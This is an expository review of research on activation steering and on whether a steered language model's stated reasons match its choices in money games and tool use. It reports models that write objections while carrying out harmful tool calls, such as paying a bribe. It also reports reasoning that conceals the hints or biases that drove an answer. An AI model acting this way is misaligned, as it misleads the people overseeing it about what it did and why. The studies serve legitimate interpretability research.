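# Does Steering a Language Model's Traits Change Its Stated Reasons as Well as Its Choices?

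## How a trait is steered, and the two outputs to compare

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording its prompt. While the model generates text, a researcher adds a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal state. A suitable vector makes the output more flattering, for example, or more generous. The method took its present form in 2023, and researchers have since used it to study traits such as sycophancy (insincere agreement with the user) and altruism.

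A language model acting for a person may split a sum of money, accept an offer or pick a software tool to run, and it will usually give reasons for what it does. Steering the model towards altruism may change the decision, the reasons or both, and the new reasons may not fit the new decision. This matters to anyone who reads a model's explanations to predict how it will act. Most of the direct evidence comes from small models with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and from one production model. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which the companies with the largest models do not generally offer to outsiders.

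### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it turns every token so far into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the result of its computation to each incoming vector. Engineers call this running total the residual stream, and the numbers in it at a given layer and token are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The small models common in this research have around 30 layers and a few thousand numbers per token at each layer.

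Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so whatever a researcher adds at layer 20 reaches every later layer. Each word the model writes also becomes part of its input, so an addition that changes one word early in an answer can change the rest.

### Making a trait direction

To find a vector for a trait, a researcher makes the model show the trait and then makes it show the opposite. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, illustrate this with the trait "evil" and a question about a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The evil answer recommends keeping the money and returning the empty wallet. The researcher collects many such answers, and many harmless answers to the same questions, then averages the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer and over the answers in each set. The last step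 is a subtraction:

*v* = (mean activation of answers with the trait) − (mean activation of answers without it)

The vector *v* is the trait direction, which some papers call a persona vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share on average, such as the topic of the questions, and keeps whatever differs.

Suppose a model had only three numbers in its residual stream. Two generous answers have the activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and two selfish answers have (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). The means are (3, 1, 1) for the generous pair and (1, 2, 1) for the selfish pair. Subtracting the selfish mean from the generous mean gives the direction for generosity, (2, −1, 0). The third entry is 0 because the third number has the same average in both pairs, even though it differs between the two generous answers.

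Steering then replaces each activation *h* at the chosen layer by

*h*′ = *h* + *c* · *v*

where *c* is the steering coefficient. Its sign sets the direction of the push and its size the strength. If the activation at some token is (0, 2, 1) and *c* is 1.5, the model carries on from (3, 0.5, 1). With *c* = −1 it carries on from (−2, 3, 1). To see how far an activation lies along the direction, one multiplies it with *v* number by number and adds up the products. In the example this gives −2 before steering, 5.5 after the positive push and −7 after the negative one. In a real model the researcher usually repeats the addition at every token the model generates.

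The same coefficient can push a model by different amounts in different papers, because the length of *v* depends on the model and the layer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues rescale the vector so that *c* is a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that raw lengths differed more than a hundredfold between layers, and they measure the coefficient in standard deviations of the model's ordinary variation along the direction. A large enough push makes the text incoherent, so experimenters look for a range of coefficients that changes the trait while the sentences still make sense.

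### From one pair of words to persona vectors

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described a simple early version of the method, which they called activation addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They took the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, "Love" and "Hate", and added it while the model continued the phrase "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from an insult to one that began "you are so beautiful". In the older model GPT-2-XL, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

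One pair of words is a noisy basis for a steering vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so that little besides the answer could vary. They tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility (willingness to accept changes from one's developers). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with a coefficient of 1 and fell to 0.45 with −1. They also had GPT-4 rate free-text answers from 1 to 10 for the same behaviours. But the letters and the free text came from separate prompts, so no explanation can be matched to a particular choice.

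Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the procedure in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their pipeline takes only a trait's name and a plain English description, and generates the contrasting instructions and the questions. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. In the version Moskvoretskii and colleagues follow, the extraction protocol combines each of 20 questions with 5 phrasings of the instruction, giving 100 answers for a trait. A filter then removes answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended trait. Without it, a model that ignored the instruction to be evil would add harmless answers to the evil set, and the difference of the means would shrink or change direction.

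Sometimes the filter has no examples to keep. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried the recipe on 53 traits in two open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any positive examples when its instructions contained the word "evil". Most other traits yielded a vector, but its effect depended heavily on how strongly the model already showed the trait. In Qwen3-8B, steering clearly raised 28 of the 53 traits from a low or middling level. Another 24 already scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points. These included all nine traits that concern carrying out tasks, such as being collaborative or goal-oriented. Steering toward a trait that the model shows by default may therefore change its text very little, however good the vector is.

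### What a trait score measures

The scores in these studies come from a judge, a second language model that rates or classifies the steered model's output. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to score each response for the trait from 0 to 100, and they checked its ratings against human ratings. Judges have weaknesses, but this check makes it reasonable to accept the basic result that the model started to recommend unethical acts when steered with the evil vector and invented information when steered with the hallucination vector.

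That result covers only text, because the pipeline builds the vector from written answers and measures success on written answers to other questions. The model never has to give anything up or commit to an action. A steered model could write warmly about helping strangers, earn a trait score of 90 for altruism, and then either keep all of the $100 it has to divide or give half away. Either choice is compatible with the score, because the questions used to compute it don't include the $100 decision.

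Kocielnik and colleagues surveyed earlier work on personality in language models and found that it almost always measured only self-report or generated text. They then compared self-report with behaviour under the same vectors, steering four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters towards risk-taking. They recorded answers to two personality questionnaires and choices in a card game and a balloon-pumping game, where continuing brings more money and a greater risk of losing it. Five of their methods, including one from Chen and colleagues, built the vector from descriptions of a kind of person. These vectors had a larger effect than random vectors in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game.

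Prompts can produce a similar split. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that when researchers told models to adopt an agreeable persona, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable, while their behaviour on tests of sycophancy and risk-taking hardly changed. Both studies show that a change in self-description does not prove a change in conduct, but neither measured reasons. A model arguing for a choice it is about to make, or has just made, may well be more consistent than one rating itself on a questionnaire, which involves no such choice.

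Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a vector for generosity. As investor in the Trust Game, whose rules follow below, the model invested 16.4% of its funds without steering, 43.2% when steered toward generosity and 2.8% when steered away from it. A trait direction can therefore change choices substantially. Their vector came from the model's activations while it played a money game under generous and selfish instructions. That is much closer to the test than a general description of a personality, which may be why this vector worked where the risk vectors failed. We cannot tell from the amounts alone whether the model's arguments changed along with its investments.

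### Games with a countable choice

Experimental economists have long used small games in which a player chooses a number or one of two moves. Researchers have also given these games to language models, usually with a stake of 100 dollars or points.

- In the Dictator Game, one player receives the money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say.
- In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the other player rejects it, both get nothing.
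- In the Trust Game, an investor sends any part of the money to a partner, and the experimenter triples it on the way. The partner then decides how much to send back.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

The Dictator Game is the clearest measure of altruism, since a purely selfish player gives zero. People give about 28% on average, according to earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite, while their unsteered Llama model gave 46.4%. The other games are harder to interpret. An offer of $50 in the Ultimatum Game can come from generosity or from fear that the other player will reject a smaller offer, and a large investment in the Trust Game can come from kindness or from hope of a good return. A researcher who records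 only the amount cannot tell these reasons apart.

### Stated reasoning before or after the choice

An experimenter can get a model's choice and its stated reasoning from a single run by asking it to decide and to explain itself, as Sun and Zhang (2026) did in *Persona Vectors in Games*. The choice is the decision that counts in the task, such as the dollars given, the move made, or the tool called. The stated reasoning is the text in which the model argues for that choice. Because both outputs answer the same prompt with the same vector active, a mismatch between them cannot be due to a difference in the questions.

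A model's written reasoning can influence its choice only if the model writes the reasoning first. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before it answers, so it is part of the input when the model chooses. The model writes a justification after it has chosen. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) describes the difference formally, with *x* as the question, *d* as the instruction about how to answer, *r* as the reasoning and *y* as the answer. With a chain of thought, the model draws *r* given *x* and *d*, then *y* given *x*, *d* and *r*. With a later justification, it draws *y* given only *x* and *d*, then *r* given *x*, *d* and *y*.

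When the model reasons before choosing, the steering vector can affect the choice directly, and also indirectly by making the model write an altruistic argument that it then follows. When the model chooses first, the vector can only affect the choice directly. The later justification can still change, both because the model now has a different choice to justify and because the vector still affects its wording. An altruistic explanation after an altruistic gift is therefore weak evidence that altruistic reasons led to the gift.

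Both sequences include the instruction *d*, which can itself affect the model's answer. Sin and colleagues compared telling models to give the final answer immediately and justify it afterwards with asking for the answer alone. Across 117 pairings of a model with a test, mostly in mathematics and science, asking for a justification raised the score in about 85%. On one set of school competition problems, Llama-3.3-70B went from 19.8% to 28.7% correct, although it wrote no reasoning before its answer. These tests do not show whether asking for reasons also changes how much money a model gives away, but that possibility is reason enough to make the same request in the steered and unsteered runs.

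Even a chain of thought that comes before the answer may have had no part in producing it, if the model had already settled on that answer. Judges can do little to detect this because they see only the text. A linear probe uses the activations instead. It is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, used to predict some fact about the model or its output. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, build a probe with the same subtraction that yields a trait direction. They ask a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and record the activation at the last token before it starts to reason. They sort 500 training examples by the model's final answer and subtract the mean activation of the "no" cases from that of the "yes" cases. For new questions, they check how closely the early activation lines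 up with this difference. They measure success by the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

The vector inside such a probe is a decision direction. It separates cases by the answer the model will give, whereas a trait direction separates responses by how much of a trait they show. A researcher can steer with either, but a vector that predicts well may not steer well, so testing whether the model uses a direction requires adding it and seeing what changes. *The Steerable Self* compares methods on small Llama models and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Difference-of-means vectors raised judge scores by about 25% at the best layer and worked in both directions, while steering along probe directions produced no reliable shift.

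## Four ways in which stated reasoning and choice can agree

When a steered model gives away $50 and explains why, the explanation may match the gift in some respects but not others. Researchers have used words such as "consistency" and "alignment" for several different kinds of agreement, which makes their results hard to compare. The four kinds that matter here are trait agreement, say-do agreement, entailment and faithfulness.

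### What each kind requires

**Trait agreement** means that the text and the choice show the trait to a similar degree and change in the same direction when the steering coefficient changes. For example, if a judge's altruism score for the text rises from 50 to 85 as the coefficient goes from 0 to 1, text and choice move together if the average gift rises from $30 to $60, but not if it stays at $30. Movement is easier to establish than similar degree because the score and the gift have different units. Half the money is a generous gift by human standards, but a score of 50 out of 100 marks a text as only moderately altruistic. Comparing degrees therefore requires first deciding which gift corresponds to which score.

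**Say-do agreement** means that the model does what it said it would do. A model that writes "I will give $40" and then transfers $40 shows this agreement, whatever its reasons. Say-do agreement can't be assessed if the text discusses considerations without announcing an act.

**Entailment** means that the choice follows from the stated reasons if they are true. Reasons seldom determine an exact sum of money, so in practice researchers use a looser standard. *CORA* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, counts a case as consistent if the reasoning supports the answer or leads to it. It counts a case as inconsistent if the reasoning points to a different answer or gives no substantive evidence for the one chosen. A reason can support a choice without being true. If a model keeps all the money because "the other player is a billionaire", that reason supports keeping it even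 if the prompt never mentioned a billionaire. The section "Invented reasons for decisions that steering has flipped" covers such cases.

**Faithfulness** means that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the choice. A reader can check the other three kinds of agreement from the text and the choice, but checking faithfulness takes an experiment because it is a claim about causes.

Four invented cases show how these can come apart. In each, a model has $100 and can give some of it to another player.

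- *The rent.* The prompt tells the model that it owes $95 in rent tonight. The model writes warmly about the other player, explains that the rent leaves only $5 to spare, and gives $5. Without the rent in the prompt it would have given $50. The speech is warm and the gift is mean, but the gift follows from the reasons, and the rent really did produce it.
- *The habit.* The model writes that the other player needs $50 for food, and gives $50. It would also have given $50 to a millionaire, because half is its usual answer. The argument is sound, but it did not cause the gift.
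- *The bus.* The prompt mentions a number 70 bus. The model writes that it likes to help people and that the bus outside is a number 70, so it will give $70. With a number 60 bus it gives $60 and cites that number instead. This explanation is faithful, and it is a bad argument.
- *The refusal.* A user tells the model to take the other player's savings. The model writes that this would be theft and that it refuses, while its tool call moves the money.

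| Case | Trait agreement | Say-do agreement | Entailment | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rent | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| The habit | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| The bus | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| The refusal | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The refusal does not agree with the choice in any of the four ways, because reasons for leaving the money alone neither support taking it nor explain why the model took it. Say-do agreement can also fail when the difference is small. If a model writes that it will give $60 but sends $50, it has not done what it wrote, even though both amounts are generous.

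*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) simulates groups of language-model agents and contains something close to the habit case. The experimenters sampled each agent's action separately from its written answer, so the action sometimes contradicted the rationale in that answer. They discarded such rationales and, where other agents would see the explanation, often had the model write a new one for the action already chosen. This happened in 11.0% of 92,874 decisions. Because the new explanations were written after the choice, they cannot have caused it.

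### Stated values and chosen actions

Mismatches also occur in unsteered models, and their rate there is the baseline for any steering experiment. The largest comparison for something like trait agreement comes from Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to get 132 settings, and took 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. For each value in each setting, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. Seven models then rated how much they agreed with the value and, in a separate task, picked one of the two actions. The researchers averaged the results over eight wordings of each task.

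GPT-4o's statements and actions disagreed in 14.25% of 7,392 pairs, the lowest rate, and GPT-3.5-turbo's in 19.22%, the highest. The gap looks much wider on Shen and colleagues' main measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of chosen actions against a value that had a matching statement with the share of statements against a value that had a matching action. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.564 and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.179, although their rates of disagreement were only 15.48% and 19.22%. The score depends on the roughly 20 to 30% of responses in which a model rejects a value, and GPT-3.5-turbo did badly on these. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, it stated disagreement with a value and then picked the action that expressed it. The raw disagreement rates, in turn, make the models look more consistent than they are, because a model that endorses most values on both tasks will often match itself by chance.

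Some mismatches also depend on how the action is interpreted. In a setting about work in India, a model rejected the value "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to a timeline. The dataset labels this as pursuing power, but many people would call it ordinary management. Human annotators with relevant cultural backgrounds judged 88% of sampled actions correct, so such doubts probably affect a minority of cases.

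The two tasks used separate prompts, so the models never argued for the action they picked. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) came closer to the comparison that steering research needs. The researchers wrote 4,941 requests for advice on everyday and ethical dilemmas. For each request, they asked a model which of ten Schwartz values its advice should encourage or discourage. The model then answered the user twice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. A judge recorded which values appeared in the reasoning and in each reply, and whether the text was for or against them. Its labels agreed fairly well with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

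Reasoning before replying lowered the match between stated values and advice in three of four models. For GPT-4o, the match, again measured as an F1 score, was 0.451 for direct replies and 0.422 after reasoning. On a subset of 500 dilemmas, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.477 to 0.432 and Qwen3-8B from 0.442 to 0.399, while Gemini-3-Flash rose from 0.477 to 0.498. Random labels would score about 0.30. Rakshit and colleagues call the pattern pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that looks principled but does not bring the action into line with the principles. The drops are small compared with the gap between any of these scores and a perfect 1.

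Their measures of what happens between the reasoning and the reply are more useful here, since both come from a single run. For each value they compute

survival = (cases with the value in both reasoning and reply) / (cases with the value in the reasoning)

Suppression is 1 − survival. Emergence is the share of cases where a value appears in the reply, out of those where it was absent from the reasoning. In GPT-4o, achievement, power and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply, while security and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) survived more often. Suppression is not necessarily a fault. It would include a person who thinks about status, decides it should not count and leaves it out of their advice, even though that person has deliberated well.

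The researchers also tried to repair the mismatch. Rewriting GPT-4o's direct replies to fit its stated values raised the score from 0.451 to 0.577 after two rounds. Correcting its reasoning and letting it write a fresh reply raised the score only from 0.432 to 0.444. Part of the first gain is to be expected, because the repair procedure and the final scoring used the same judging method, though human raters also preferred the rewritten replies. The second result suggests that a change in a model's reasoning may not carry over into what it then does.

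### Refusals beside completed actions

In the advice study, the action was itself text. It is easier to check whether a model's words match its actions when the action is a tool call, because the software records exactly what the model did. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 108 unethical workplace requests, such as an instruction to show only male candidates for a job. Each request came in five languages and six versions, one plain and five with a sentence of social pressure, such as "Legal already reviewed it". Each version ran under two sets of standing instructions, one of which told the model to refuse harmful requests, for a total of 194,400 trials. The models had 21 ordinary office tools, none harmful in itself, so they could not recognise a bad request from a tool's name.

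In 16,822 trials the model called a tool that could do more than look something up, and gave it at least one meaningful argument. A judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, read the request, the calls and the model's final message. It classed 86.19% of these trials as plain compliance. In 8.57% the model made the harmful call but also refused or raised an ethical objection. Another 4.07% were defensive uses, such as reporting the request to the compliance department, and the rest were unclear. Harmful calls with a refusal or objection make up about 0.7% of all trials, because in most trials the model made no substantive call.

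Models differed widely from the average in how often they objected or refused. Llama-4-Scout did so in 50.37% of its 272 substantive calls, and Llama-3.1-8B in 37.55% of 1,603. Qwen3-14B made the most substantive calls, 3,036, but objected in only 4.08% of them, and GPT-4.1 did so in 1.03% of 97. Six models never did, but each made 79 or fewer substantive calls. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made none, so their rates are undefined. Pooled rates also varied by language, from 3.19% in Spanish to 16.14% in Mandarin, though much of the Mandarin figure comes from Llama-3.1-8B. A steering experiment should therefore compare each model's steered rate with its unsteered rate in the same language.

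The say-do pattern clearly exists, but its frequency, estimated at 8.57%, is uncertain by a factor of two or more. Bonás and colleagues had one author label 83 Portuguese cases without knowing which model had produced them. The author agreed with the judge, o4-mini, on 14 of the 21 cases it had put in the say-do category. Correcting the overall rate for the judge's errors in both directions gives 12.89%, with an interval from 4.89% to 24.08%. Two other judges, from Anthropic and Google, found the pattern in 8.24% and 6.92% of a shared sample, close to o4-mini's 8.73%.

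The category also covers more than failures of say-do agreement. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-14B to bribe an environmental inspector with 50,000 reais and record the payment as consulting. The model called the payment tool, confirmed that it had carried out the request, and added that bribery is prohibited and that legal alternatives exist. Its report matches its action, so say-do agreement arguably holds. Trait agreement fails because the model expressed scruples but did not act on them. The judge saw only the final message, which a model may write after its tool calls, so some of these objections may have come too late to affect the model's actions.

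Even a plain announcement can be hard to extract from free text. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared the move each model announced with the move it made. When a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the announced and actual moves appeared to differ in 26.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions. When the model stated its decision on a separate labelled line, they differed in 0.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 22.0% to 1.8%. The phrase search had often picked up moves that the model considered and rejected. In a steering experiment, this error could easily be mistaken for an effect of steering on the match between words and choices, because a vector that makes a model mention more options would raise the apparent mismatch without changing what the model does.

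### Conclusions that do not follow

The poker study also gives one of the cleanest measurements of entailment. Wang had each model write down four things before moving: its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, the rule it was using, and its decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance at 0.42 and the price at 0.167. Its rule was to raise if the chance exceeded the price by more than 0.05. It made the more cautious move of calling instead, citing its hand's marginal strength, which the rule doesn't take into account. Readers can see this failure from the text alone, without knowing which move was best.

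Wang found 218 errors of this kind in a run of about 1,900 decisions, and 99.5% of them were on the cautious side. A model that could not compare two numbers would have erred in both directions. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. In DeepSeek-Reasoner they made up 8% of the classifiable errors, compared with a third in Haiku. The one-sidedness matters for steering because a leaning towards caution changed the decision while the stated rule stayed the same. A steering vector for caution or generosity might do the same, and a researcher could detect it by checking each choice against the model's own rule.

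How often the reasoning entails the answer also varies with the task. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) reports that none of three models gave reasoning that failed to support its answer in Agentic Misalignment, a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. Such cases were much more common in tests of what models know about their own situation. Some models seemed to shorten or abandon their reasoning when they had to answer in a fixed format. A money game in which the answer must be a single number could have the same effect, with or without a steering vector.

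### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still be wrong about why the model made its choice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. Its example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about how the program made the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

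They conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings at all. People cannot see the process inside the model, and would not need the explanation if they could, so they can rate only its plausibility. A judge model has the same limitation. It can score the trait, find the announced act and assess the argument, but a high rating on any of these is not evidence of what caused the choice.

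Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the process it describes. They prefer to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

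### Changing the input and reading the explanation

In the most common of these tests, researchers change something in the prompt, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions what they changed. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, for instance by attributing one answer to an authority or by making the correct answers in earlier examples follow a pattern. These features shifted the models' answers on a range of reasoning problems, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

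Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, and counted how often a model whose answer the hint had changed acknowledged it. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using hints such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B" and a fake answer key. The score is

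faithfulness rate = (answers changed to the hinted option, with the hint acknowledged) / (answers changed to the hinted option)

The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, and 35.5% of the time when it was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

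These numbers depend a good deal on the procedure. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, using more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Two methods of classifying the text gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% on the same set of changed answers. The rate also depends on which text is examined. A rough keyword count found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A study of "stated reasons" based only on the short justification shown to the user could reach the opposite conclusion from one based on the chain of thought.

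Later versions of the test try to ensure that the hint caused the change. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model gets right without a hint, hints at a wrong answer, and drops the multiple-choice options so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. Even when the hint did cause the change, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, the reasoning may be faithful without mentioning it. For example, the hint might lead the model to look for arguments for option B and find one that determines its answer. The written argument then did produce the answer, so the explanation is incomplete but not false. A mention of the hint also proves little, since the model may bring it up in a final check after reaching its answer some other way.

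Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test the ordinary contents of the question, without planting a hint. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time and cited skills, character and age. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender.

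A second model lists the concepts in a question, such as age or gender, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The causal effect of a concept is the average shift in the distribution of answers when it changes, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (which is 0 when two distributions are identical). The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two effects across the concepts in a question. It is near 1 if the explanations cite the concepts that affect the answers and leave out the others, and negative if they do the opposite.

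On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the intervals are too wide for the ranking to mean much. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which of them is incompetent. The men's wealth had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers (0.64, against 0.03 for what each man was doing). Its explanations never mentioned wealth and always mentioned what the men were doing, which gave a score of −0.34. Matton and colleagues found that removing the information about wealth made GPT-4o much more willing to name one of the men. Part of the unstated influence was therefore probably the model's training to avoid judging people by their social group, rather than prejudice.

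### What these tests miss in a steered model

All of these methods test for causes in the prompt, whereas steering puts the cause in the activations. A version of the hint test could still count the choices that changed when the vector was added, but it is not clear what would count as acknowledging the vector, because the prompt contains no sentence about a professor that the model could cite or conceal. Adding hints to a steered model's prompt would show whether steering makes the model more or less open about hints, but not why it gave away more money.

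The concept test has a different limitation. Suppose an unsteered model gives $20 to a poor player and $10 to a rich one, and a vector for altruism adds $30 to both gifts. The steered model gives the poor player $50 and explains that the player is poor. The experimenter swaps "poor" for "rich", sees the gift fall to $40, and concludes that poverty matters, as the model wrote. That is correct, but poverty accounts for only $10 of the gift, while the vector accounts for $30. The vector is active in both versions of the prompt, so its effect cancels out of the comparison. The explanation can therefore get a perfect faithfulness score while omitting the main cause.

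An explanation can leave out the vector without being misleading. A different vector might raise the gift to the poor player to $50 and leave the gift to the rich one at $10. The effect of poverty would then have grown from $10 to $40, and "because the player is poor" would fairly explain most of the gift. Switching the other player between rich and poor at several steering coefficients would distinguish this vector from the earlier one, since only this one makes the gift depend more on the other player's need. This test wouldn't show whether the model's written words about poverty affected the gift. That requires experiments that hold the text fixed, which are covered in "Whether the stated reason is what produces the choice".

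## Altruism and forgiveness steered in economic games

Sun and Zhang give the most direct answer so far to whether a steered model's stated reasons and choices change together, which can be asked before whether the reasons produced the choices. They steered a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, towards altruism and then towards forgiveness, had it play games for money, and recorded both what it did and what it wrote. What the model wrote and its choices about money mostly changed together under altruism steering, but they moved in opposite directions in half of the situations tested under forgiveness steering.

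### A vector made from written advice

Sun and Zhang started from a short description of altruistic responses, which "emphasize benefiting other people, often at a cost or risk to the speaker" and expect nothing in return. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering. The researchers collected answers to each dilemma under ten instructions, five encouraging altruism and five encouraging self-interest.

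GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, rated every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They then ran these answers through Qwen and subtracted the mean activations in the usual way to get one vector for each of the model's 28 layers. They steered with the vector from layer 20, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret.

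Nearly all the instructions concern what a text should emphasise, recommend or advocate. The self-interested ones are rather mild. One asks for answers framed around "reciprocity and fair exchange", and another advises protecting one's own time and resources. None tells the model to be greedy or asks it to divide a sum of money. The vector therefore separates generous advice from prudent advice, and only the games can show whether it also affects the model's conduct.

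### Six games and three measures

The six games are the Dictator Game, the Ultimatum Game, the Trust Game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Overfishing and the Apology Game. In Overfishing, two players each take up to 100 fish from a shared lake, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 in total. In the Apology Game, the model has caused the other player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation, up to $100.

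Each prompt ended with a concrete question, such as how many dollars the model would give. Sun and Zhang asked for the decision and a brief justification, but did not analyse answers that gave the decision first separately from those that gave the reasons first. Their results can show that the justifications and decisions changed together, but not that the change in justifications caused the change in decisions.

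They took three measurements from each answer:

- The trait score is the judge's rating of the answer from 0 to 100.
- The projection shows how far the answer's average activation at layer 20 lies along the altruism vector.
- The choice is the amount or move that GPT-4.1-mini extracted from the answer.

The trait score covers the whole answer, including the decision. It rose faster in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in any other game, which Sun and Zhang attribute to the judge's tendency to rate any defection as unaltruistic. As the model cooperated more often, the average score rose regardless of the justifications. Some agreement between score and choice is therefore expected because the score includes the choice. Disagreement is more informative because it appears even though the judge can see the model's choice.

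Sun and Zhang first checked the vector on unsteered answers. Instructions to be altruistic raised both the trait score and the projection. Instructions to be self-interested gave about the same results as no instruction. Qwen may play these games selfishly by default, and if so, it would be hard to make it more selfish.

### Larger gifts and kinder words

In the Dictator Game, the unsteered model gave away $15 on average, about half of what people give. With a steering coefficient of 3, it gave as much as $55. An average gift above $50 is more than an equal split. Steering also raised offers in the Ultimatum Game and payments in the Apology Game.

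The vocabulary changed at least as much. Sun and Zhang counted how often certain words appeared per answer:

| Word | Coefficient −3 | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "utility" (Dictator Game) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "payoff" (Apology Game) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| "kind" | 0 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

These counts are crude, since "kind" also appears in phrases like "what kind of". But they don't depend on a judge and they exclude the size of the gift, so they are better evidence of a change in the text itself than the trait scores are.

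The arguments changed as well. When steered away from altruism, the model reasoned about maximising its payoff, noted that its choice would have no future consequences, and concluded that it should keep as much as possible. When steered towards altruism, it wrote about "making a difference" to the other player even though the two would not interact again. The model thus used the fact that the game is played once in both arguments, first as a reason to keep the money and then as something that kindness should overcome. Each argument supports the choice that goes with it, so entailment seems to hold under moderate steering in the answers that Sun and Zhang describe, though they did not measure it across the whole sample.

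### Steering away from altruism

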